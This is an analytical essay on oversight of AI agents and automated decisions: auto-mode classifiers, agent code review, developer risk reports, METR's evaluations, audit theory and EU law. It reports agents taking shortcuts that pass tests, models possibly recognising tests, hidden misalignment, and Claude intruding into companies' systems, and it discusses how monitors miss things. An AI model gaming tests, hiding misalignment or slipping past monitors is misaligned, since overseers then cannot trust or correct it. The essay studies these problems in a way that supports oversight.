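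The March tests also give the false-alarm rate, which was missing from the trial with paid testers. An early version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so its good score did not come from blocking everything. However, false alarms make the number of blocks hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer's team that found a block in roughly 10 per cent of its sessions, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, about a tenth of 26-action sessions would contain a block even if the agent did nothing wrong.

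In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks on each of three Claude models, using instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

### A low bar and a higher one

The case for auto mode is strongest for people who had stopped checking. Users who had switched the prompts off lost no human review by adopting it. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and its catch rate stayed flat as sessions went on. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that let any Python program run without approval, so it reviews commands that many "manual" users had exempted.

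Anthropic conceded in March that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. On the March figures, though, it would be a regression only if that person caught more than 83 per cent of the actions that went too far. Yan's participants caught only about 60 per cent, in easier conditions. The two sets of actions differ, but few people could probably stay above 83 per cent all day.

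A better comparison would be with a mixed arrangement, in which the classifier handles routine commands and a person must approve the few that could do the most damage. Claude Code allows this, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic has not published a test of how well the combination works. It might work less well than hoped, since Yan's participants checked no better when they saw fewer prompts. But a company whose classifier outperforms an inattentive person may still not be making the best use of that person's time.

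The user also gets control back at a bad moment. Three unrelated false alarms in a row are extremely unlikely, so when the prompts return, either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't or the classifier keeps flagging something legitimate. The user has to work out which it is. She may be hours into a task she hasn't been following, and like Bainbridge's operators, she has had little recent practice.

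### Who would notice a decline?

A user who accepts the default now trusts the classifier to recognise a bad command. She knows how well it does this only from test results that Anthropic published, including those from outside testers. Those tests covered particular versions, so she also trusts Anthropic to keep later versions at least as good. The built-in rules change between releases, and according to Anthropic's guide, users who keep them receive each update. A company can write its own rules instead, but it then has to maintain them.

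If the classifier got stricter, the user would soon notice. Claude Code keeps a list of the actions it has blocked, but not of the bad actions it wrongly allowed, because a classifier that could identify them would have blocked them.

Suppose the classifier reviews 200 of her agent's actions a day, one in a thousand is bad, and it misses 17 per cent of the bad ones. One bad action gets through about every 29 working days. If the miss rate doubles, one gets through about every 15 working days, and she would need to spot and date several accidents over many months to notice the change. The classifier also raises false alarms on 0.4 per cent of actions, or about four times a week. If that doubled to eight, she would probably complain within two weeks. If the classifier blocked too little, she would think it had improved because it interrupted her less.

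Anthropic is much better placed to notice a decline, because it can rerun its tests on every version and look for trends across thousands of customers' sessions. But customers will complain far more often about false alarms than about misses they never discovered, so commercial pressure mostly favours blocking less. Anthropic's March set of 52 real actions was also too small to reveal a modest decline reliably, though the company said it would keep expanding the set.

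### Code that no person reviews

Faster agents also produce more code for someone to review. Anthropic reports that teams and companies that adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, though the keenest adopters may have been more productive anyway. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Many teams therefore use AI for code review too. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five code reviews on its platform involves an agent.

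A few teams have stopped requiring people to review code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any of it by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed the company's coding agent, Codex. People may review a change but don't have to. Agents review each other's work, revise it until every agent reviewer approves it, and often merge it themselves. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to agents too.

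Lopopolo justifies this by saying that when agents work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the formula for what a check is worth, this means that L, the loss from a bad change, is small. That is plausible for an internal product whose users can report a fault and get it fixed the same day, but less so for a leaked password or lost records, which no later correction can undo. Agents also wrote the tests and defined the dashboards, so much of the evidence that reaches the engineers comes from the same source as the code. User reports are independent of that source. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

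One team at the security software company StrongDM has a rule that "code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that the team's agents at first took shortcuts that passed the tests without doing the job. The team responded by writing scenarios that describe what a user wants to achieve, often storing them apart from the code. A model then estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Jira so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

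This is a more serious replacement for review than asking one agent to approve another's work, because it tests what the software does. But a scenario can only reveal problems that someone thought to include, and security software often fails in ways nobody anticipated. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't ready for it. Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo reports how many faults reached users, so their accounts show that teams can work this way but not how safe the results are.

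### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A second reviewer helps most when she catches what the first one missed. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may fail to do this, because a misunderstanding that produced a fault can also make the fault look correct.

Suppose agents write 1,000 changes and 20 contain a fault. An automated reviewer that catches 80 per cent of faults lets four through. But if ten of the 20 come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, it might catch only one of those and eight of the other ten, letting 11 through. A second reviewer built on the same model would catch about two of the 11. A person who catches only 40 per cent of faults, but catches both kinds equally often, would catch four or five. She is a much weaker reviewer on average, but more useful here because she doesn't share the model's misunderstandings.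 This advantage isn't guaranteed, since the paid testers caught very few of the commands that auto mode's classifier had missed.

OpenAI has published some evidence about its own code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as its code writer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that authors changed their code after 46 per cent of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53 per cent of its comments on people's. They take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code. But these figures measure how useful the comments were, so they do not count faults that both the writer and the reviewer missed.

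Another test used faults that people had already confirmed, and the reviewer found a larger share of them in human-written code than in AI-written code. The reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, or the AI's faults may be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure directly whether the model is learning to get past its own checks.

They also chose to have the reviewer raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss somewhat more faults, because developers ignore a noisy tool. That suits a tool that assists a human reader, but it makes a review without comments weaker evidence that the code is sound. They call over-reliance "a serious risk" for this reason. The Claude Code team made the opposite choice for its own code reviewer. O'Reilly quotes the Claude Code team as saying that a team that wants AI review to be a "load-bearing"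 part of its process needs the most comprehensive review possible.

Auto mode's classifier has the same problem, because in March it ran on a Claude model and judged the actions of Claude models. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier protects it against persuasion, but not against a misunderstanding that both models share. An architect at a telecoms company wants one AI system to write code and a different one to write the guardrails around it, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work. Models from different companies may still share some errors, because they learn from much of the same public text.

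### Releasing the human

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed the architect and 17 other senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Nearly all 18 treated human approval as today's default, but many expected people to move to supervising from a distance. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry said that people must be involved at the start, and that firms can "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system builds. Three others expressed similar expectations, including one who said he doesn't trust AI at all and relies on the controls around it, which currently include human validation.

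Eighteen people chosen for their expertise can't tell us how common this expectation is, and they may be wrong. But the consultant also described engineers who were more confident than their evidence justified. They had given an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests, so their confidence rested on an earlier version. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and a fail-safe shut it down.

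When failures must be extremely rare, gathering enough evidence from experience takes a very long time. One of the 18 is working on driver-assistance systems with a target of no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of dividing three by the number of clean cases, a manufacturer would need 300 million hours without a failure to support that claim. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours, and a major software update could make the earlier ones irrelevant. If the manufacturer stopped using human reviewers after one year without a failure, it would have about an eighth of the evidence its target requires.

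## Checking the controls instead of the work

An employer can't read every command its agents run, but it can test whether its sandbox is secure. If a security team spends two days trying to break out of the sandbox, its findings apply to every command run inside it. This is a second-order check, which examines the controls around the work instead of the work itself. It takes about the same effort however many commands the agents run, so it looks more attractive as the work grows. Financial auditors adopted second-order checks for the same reason long before AI agents existed.

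### How auditors came to rely on controls

An auditor could once check every entry in a small company's books. As companies grew, auditors tested samples instead and asked how the company prevented mistakes. If one employee approves a payment, a second sends it and a third compares the ledger with the bank statement, an error is less likely to go unnoticed, so the auditor can check fewer payments.

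Auditing textbooks express this trade-off as a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts with a serious error in them. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it too.

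Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 per cent risk of overlooking a problem that affects 1 per cent of invoices. If she assumes that the problem exists and the controls are useless, she must rely entirely on her own tests and needs a sample of 299 invoices without an error. If she thinks the controls would miss such a problem only a fifth of the time, she can accept a detection risk of 25 per cent and needs only 138 invoices, so she checks 161 fewer because of her opinion of the controls. If that opinion is wrong and the controls do nothing, her real risk is 25 per cent, and a clean sample of 138 probably won't alert her.

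Auditors therefore ask whether a control is well designed and whether it operated throughout the period. AI developers can pass the first test and fail the second. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

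### Comfort without knowledge

The best-known critic of second-order checking is Michael Power, a British professor of accounting. His 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*, described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He developed the argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power, 1999), a book first published in 1997.

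Power starts from a demand for assurance about work that the people paying for it can't judge. The auditors often can't judge it either, at least not at a price anyone will pay, so they examine the organisation's own system of checking, which Power calls the control of control. To pass, an organisation has to produce records that an auditor can examine. It may give that job to a few administrators and leave everyone else's work unchanged, or its staff may start shaping their work to suit the records. Nobody has an independent measure of how much assurance an audit provides, so it is hard to tell a good audit from a bad one. Audits do reliably produce comfort, the feeling that somebody has looked. After a scandal, people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

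This could happen with AI permission prompts. Suppose a company's policy says that a named employee must approve every risky command. An auditor checks a year's log, finds a name beside every command and reports that the control worked. But the auditor has confirmed only that people clicked. In Anthropic's trial, paid testers approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands they saw, and their log would have looked just as complete.

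Some scholars think Power's thesis has been applied more widely than its evidence supports. In *There is no such thing as an audit society*, Maltby (2007) first concedes that the thesis was extraordinarily successful for academic work about audit, and attributes much of that success to its admirers. A concept broad enough to cover a bank's accounts, a hospital's waiting lists and a university's teaching may not explain much about any of them. *In checking, we trust*, by the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor, is far more sympathetic. Bogdanor found it hard to disagree with Power's conclusion that the audit explosion was unlikely to bring greater transparency or democracy, and complained mainly that the book was too short.

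A more practical objection is that an audit should be compared with no audit rather than with complete knowledge. An audit that catches a tenth of all frauds and deters a few more may be worth its fee. Power identified a real danger, but someone has to investigate a particular audit to find out whether it gives more comfort than knowledge.

### Who guards the guardians?

Outsiders also have to trust the auditor. Shapiro (1987) built a general theory around this problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*. She uses "agent" in an older sense, for a person or organisation that acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. For example, a pension fund is an agent whose principals are its savers.

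Principals can protect themselves by dealing only with people they know, writing a detailed contract, spreading their investments or doing the job themselves. Shapiro focuses on cases where none of these works, because the agent is a distant organisation that the principal can't instruct, watch or evaluate. She calls the trust that remains "impersonal trust". It is close to what Luhmann called "system trust", but Shapiro defines it by what the principal can't do, regardless of how the principal feels.

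Principals in this position rely on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, such as professional rules, licences, inspectors and insurance. Each imitates something the principal would do herself if she could. Investors, for example, depend on independent auditors because opening a company's books to everyone would reveal secrets to its competitors. But the guardians are trustees too, since an investor without access to the books can't check whether the auditor read them carefully.

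If a guardian watches the auditor, someone then has to watch the guardian. Shapiro expected the layers to keep growing rather than end with somebody who needs no watching, because people respond to failures of trust "by conferring even more trust", usually on a new layer of specialists. She thought the extra layers can do harm, because they create new opportunities for abuse and can encourage worse performance. For instance, a bank that can sell its loans to others has less reason to be careful about whom it lends to.

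She also noticed that agents often volunteer for supervision because it reassures customers and attracts business. A company that invites inspectors may still learn something from them, but it probably chose the inspectors and wrote their terms. Outsiders should read those terms before they take comfort from the inspection.

The regress of checkers checking checkers is less of a problem if each one examines the evidence herself. Suppose a developer's safety tests catch 80 of 100 faults. An outside evaluator who examines the raw test records and catches half of the remaining faults leaves ten, and a second evaluator who does the same leaves five. Now suppose the first evaluator reads only the developer's report. She may find a mistake in its arithmetic, but she has almost no way to find the 20 faults the tests missed, because the report doesn't mention them. An evaluator who reviews her review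 is even further from the evidence. More layers of checking help when the added checkers examine the work directly, but in a long series of reports about reports, only the first may be based on such an examination.

### Judging the people who build the aircraft

Aviation is often cited as proof that regulators can make a dangerous technology safe. In *Trust and Technology* (2010), the sociologist John Downer examined how the FAA approves new aircraft designs. He argues that the agency lacks the hands-on knowledge to judge the designs itself, so it delegates much of that work to the manufacturers and evaluates whether their experts can be trusted.

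Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme can confirm that rate, because it would require three billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day more than 800 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from assumptions about how parts fail and whether they fail independently. Judging those assumptions requires knowing the design closely, and most of the people who know it that well work for the manufacturer.

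Downer calls this an epistemic barrier. He argues that because of it, the FAA delegates many technical judgements to the manufacturer's own engineers and focuses more on whether those engineers are competent and honest than on the technology itself. Critics usually call such delegation regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has come to control its regulator. Downer thinks some delegation is unavoidable, since a regulator that refused to delegate would still lack the knowledge to make these judgements itself.

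If Downer is right, the FAA's inspections can't explain why flying is so safe. In a later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), he credits long experience with designs that change slowly. Manufacturers reuse most of a proven aircraft's design in the next one, and investigators study each accident in detail. AI developers, who replace a model within months, have little experience of this kind.

### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

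Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the builder. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

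The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to do much of the certification on its behalf. The unit's members were Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In its 2020 final report, the House of Representatives' transportation committee cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to the House committee, a Boeing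 test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond in four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test result.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess what Boeing proposed. Separate groups had received the information in fragments, so none could easily see the combined effect of the changes. The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its concealment of information, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

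The case supports part of Downer's argument. The FAA did depend on Boeing's people, and its approval was only as good as what they told it. But an outsider could have understood the facts it lacked. They were few and simple (one sensor, 2.5 degrees and ten seconds), and an FAA engineer who had seen them together would have had good reason to ask questions. Downer's barrier may explain why regulators delegate judgement, but it doesn't justify leaving them without the basic facts, and a manufacturer can use the real difficulty of the subject to hide its failure to report them.

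### What an AI developer asks others to believe

AI developers' published safety reports work similarly, since the developer both runs the tests and interprets the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, and its longest argument concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

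The argument has eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe unknown misalignment throughout its behaviour. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. If a model were misaligned anyway, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were both unknown and pervasive.

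Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. Its report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well find gaps in an argument, but Claude's opinion is weak evidence that Claude is safe.

Cotra, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone can audit arguments of this kind yet. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Outside evaluators of AI risk therefore lack an equivalent of the rules that accountants check accounts against, and mostly have to give their own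 expert opinion on another expert's judgement.

### METR's October review

The non-profit METR has given such opinions on Anthropic's reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft both with and without redactions. A later METR review (2026) used a version with five passages that the public could not read.

The October 2026 review of the misalignment argument was based on less information. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the August report, so they could not examine the test records or the models' training, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but says they did not affect its conclusions.

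Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their conclusion therefore becomes less reassuring with each improvement in capability. If it had rested on the training, it might also have applied to a more capable successor trained in the same way.

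METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This doesn't contradict its verdict on risk. A doctor may think a young patient with no symptoms is probably healthy and still say that the scan was too blurred to rule out a tumour. Similarly, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

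Anthropic left some examples that METR saw out of the public report. These examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, they made the public report more reassuring about monitoring than the internal one. Readers have to trust METR that the monitoring looked weaker, and they can't tell how much weaker. METR in turn had to trust that the internal report described the underlying records accurately. Anthropic's own staff may be the only people who have compared the report with the records.

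### More access, and more secrets

Anthropic announced a different arrangement five days before that review came out. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Shapiro gave almost the same explanation for why investors need auditors.

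Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible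 interpretations, so a reader who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to reach that view.

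| Review in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact; METR could disclose that it had | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

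METR learned more with better access, but its readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. This much secrecy isn't always necessary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise.

### Telling an informative check from a ritual

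A second-order check is informative if bad controls would probably have produced a different result. Suppose an evaluator endorses 95 of every 100 developers with sound controls and 80 of every 100 with unsound controls. A reader who thought a developer had a 50 per cent chance of having sound controls should raise that only to 54 per cent after an endorsement. If the evaluator endorsed only 30 of every 100 developers with unsound controls, the reader should raise it to 76 per cent. Nobody knows these rates for AI evaluators, but some features of a check make it more likely to catch bad controls.

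Access to raw evidence matters most, because without it the evaluator can only find what the developer already wrote down. Even preparing that access can sometimes uncover problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while assembling material METR had requested, before METR had examined it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

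An evaluator also needs the freedom to publish. If a developer can veto a review, readers may never know that unfavourable reviews existed, so they can conclude little from a favourable one. A right to redact does less damage, provided the evaluator can say that something is missing and whether it mattered, as METR's November terms allowed. Readers still can't see what the missing evidence showed, but they know the argument is incomplete.

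Payment can distort a check even when nobody asks the auditor to lie. The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much of this was due to payment alone. The second check seems to have helped because it involved measuring the pollution at the chimney again, not just reviewing the auditor's report.

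Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. But an evaluator can depend on a company for more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

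The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Better rules may not resolve the objection about social ties, because evaluators who work among a company's staff for months will learn more but also make friends there. The FAA's delegates at Boeing had excellent access. Rotating the evaluators might help, but it would lose some of what they had learned.

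A record of adverse findings is the easiest of these features for an outsider to check, and METR has one. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). METR found the evidence in the report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same answer, up to about 17 per cent of staff could have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

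The review caught a miscounted survey answer, so it was probably more than a ritual. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in May, as it did in October and November. Those reviews show that METR will publish criticism of a company's evidence, but not what would happen if it told a developer that a model was too dangerous to use when the developer had already built a business on that model and could end the evaluators' access.

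## What the law asks of the human overseer

METR can inspect Anthropic only because Anthropic lets it in. The European Union's AI Act will soon make human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that rank job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Writing software is not on the high-risk list, so the rules usually won't cover the engineer's coding agent. They will cover a loan officer who uses an AI credit score to help decide applications, and she can stop checking just as easily as the engineer did.

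### What "effectively overseen" means

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists five requirements that apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may be a weak remedy, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were no more careful than the rest.

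Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But the Act leaves them free to organise their own resources. A bank could give one loan officer 400 applications in an eight-hour day, leaving her 72 seconds for each. A sensible reading of "necessary support" would include enough time to read the file, and the Commission could say so in the guidelines it has to write on both articles.

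If the loan officer misses an error, the provider can say that it supplied the warnings and the stop button, and the bank can say that it appointed a trained person. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors she catches. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, thought that reading such a requirement into the draft Act would go too far, and the current wording doesn't add one. A court might still decide that oversight counts as effective only if there is evidence that it works.

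It is also debatable whether an overseer should always be able to overrule the system. Laux points out that Airbus built flight systems that can overrule a pilot to prevent human error. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where this would increase the risk or make the system perform worse, but the current text has no such exception.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm about one in 25, but if the second person simply follows the first, the rate stays at one in five. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers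 the rule disproportionate.

### Later dates and older systems

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Laux had expected those standards to supply much of the detail about oversight that the Act leaves out.

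Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore install a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it.

The amendment did not change Articles 14 and 26, but it relaxed a separate duty to make staff AI-literate. Employers must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The loan officer's employer will still have to show that she is competent, because Article 26 specifically requires competence of overseers.

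### When a decision counts as human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in.

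The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a signature were enough to make a decision human, any company could avoid the rule by hiring someone to sign. In 2017 guidelines that Laux quotes, Europe's data protection authorities therefore called for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

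The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

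The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses almost every applicant whose score is too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

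So a credit agency can't escape Article 22 by pointing to a clerk at the bank. But the ruling doesn't settle how much the clerk must do for the bank's own decision to count as human. The Court treated the score as the decision, so it didn't need to examine what the clerk did with it. It also stressed that three parties were involved, so a bank that calculates its own scores could still argue that its loan officer makes the decision.

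The Court's test also measures how much a score influences the decision, not whether the human overseer checked it. Suppose a loan officer refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. She may have read all 100 files and agreed with the score 98 times, or she may have read hardly any. The test makes sense for the applicants, because their outcomes almost always match the score either way. It is much less useful to an employer who wants to know whether the officer is doing her job.

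Article 22 may change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' draft compromise appeared to drop this change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October and must now negotiate with the Parliament. The existing text applies until they reach a deal.

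### Meeting the rule without checking

Suppose the AI Act's duties now apply and a bank has appointed a loan officer to oversee its AI scoring system. She has a training certificate, the authority to overrule any score and a button that stops the system. In her first week she reads 400 files and overrules 12 scores. By the tenth week she confirms every score without reading the file. She still has the certificate, the authority and the button, and the log still shows her name beside each decision.

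The bank is probably breaking the law by then, because oversight by someone who reads nothing is a token gesture. But an inspector who asks for the usual documents would learn only that the bank gave the job to a suitable person. Some companies offer even less. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams asked to document human oversight tend to "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough".

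A more persistent inspector could notice that the officer's overrides had fallen from 12 a week to none, but a better credit model would also cause that drop. If the officer knew inspectors counted overrides, she could reject a few scores each week without opening a file.

### Green: rules that make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm even when everyone means well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency with doubts about an algorithm can satisfy critics by promising that a person will review its output, and then adopt a system it might otherwise have rejected. If the system later harms someone, the agency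 and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year and its staff wrongly refuse 300 of them. An algorithm would wrongly refuse 600, but the agency expects reviewers to catch 80 per cent of those errors, which would leave only 120. The agency buys the algorithm, but the reviewers catch only 20 per cent, so 480 people are wrongly refused benefits, 180 more than before.

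A defender of the rule could answer that without reviewers the figure would have been 600. That is right if the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway. Green's argument is strongest where the agency would not have bought it without the promise of review. This will vary, and some agencies may automate because of budget pressure alone.

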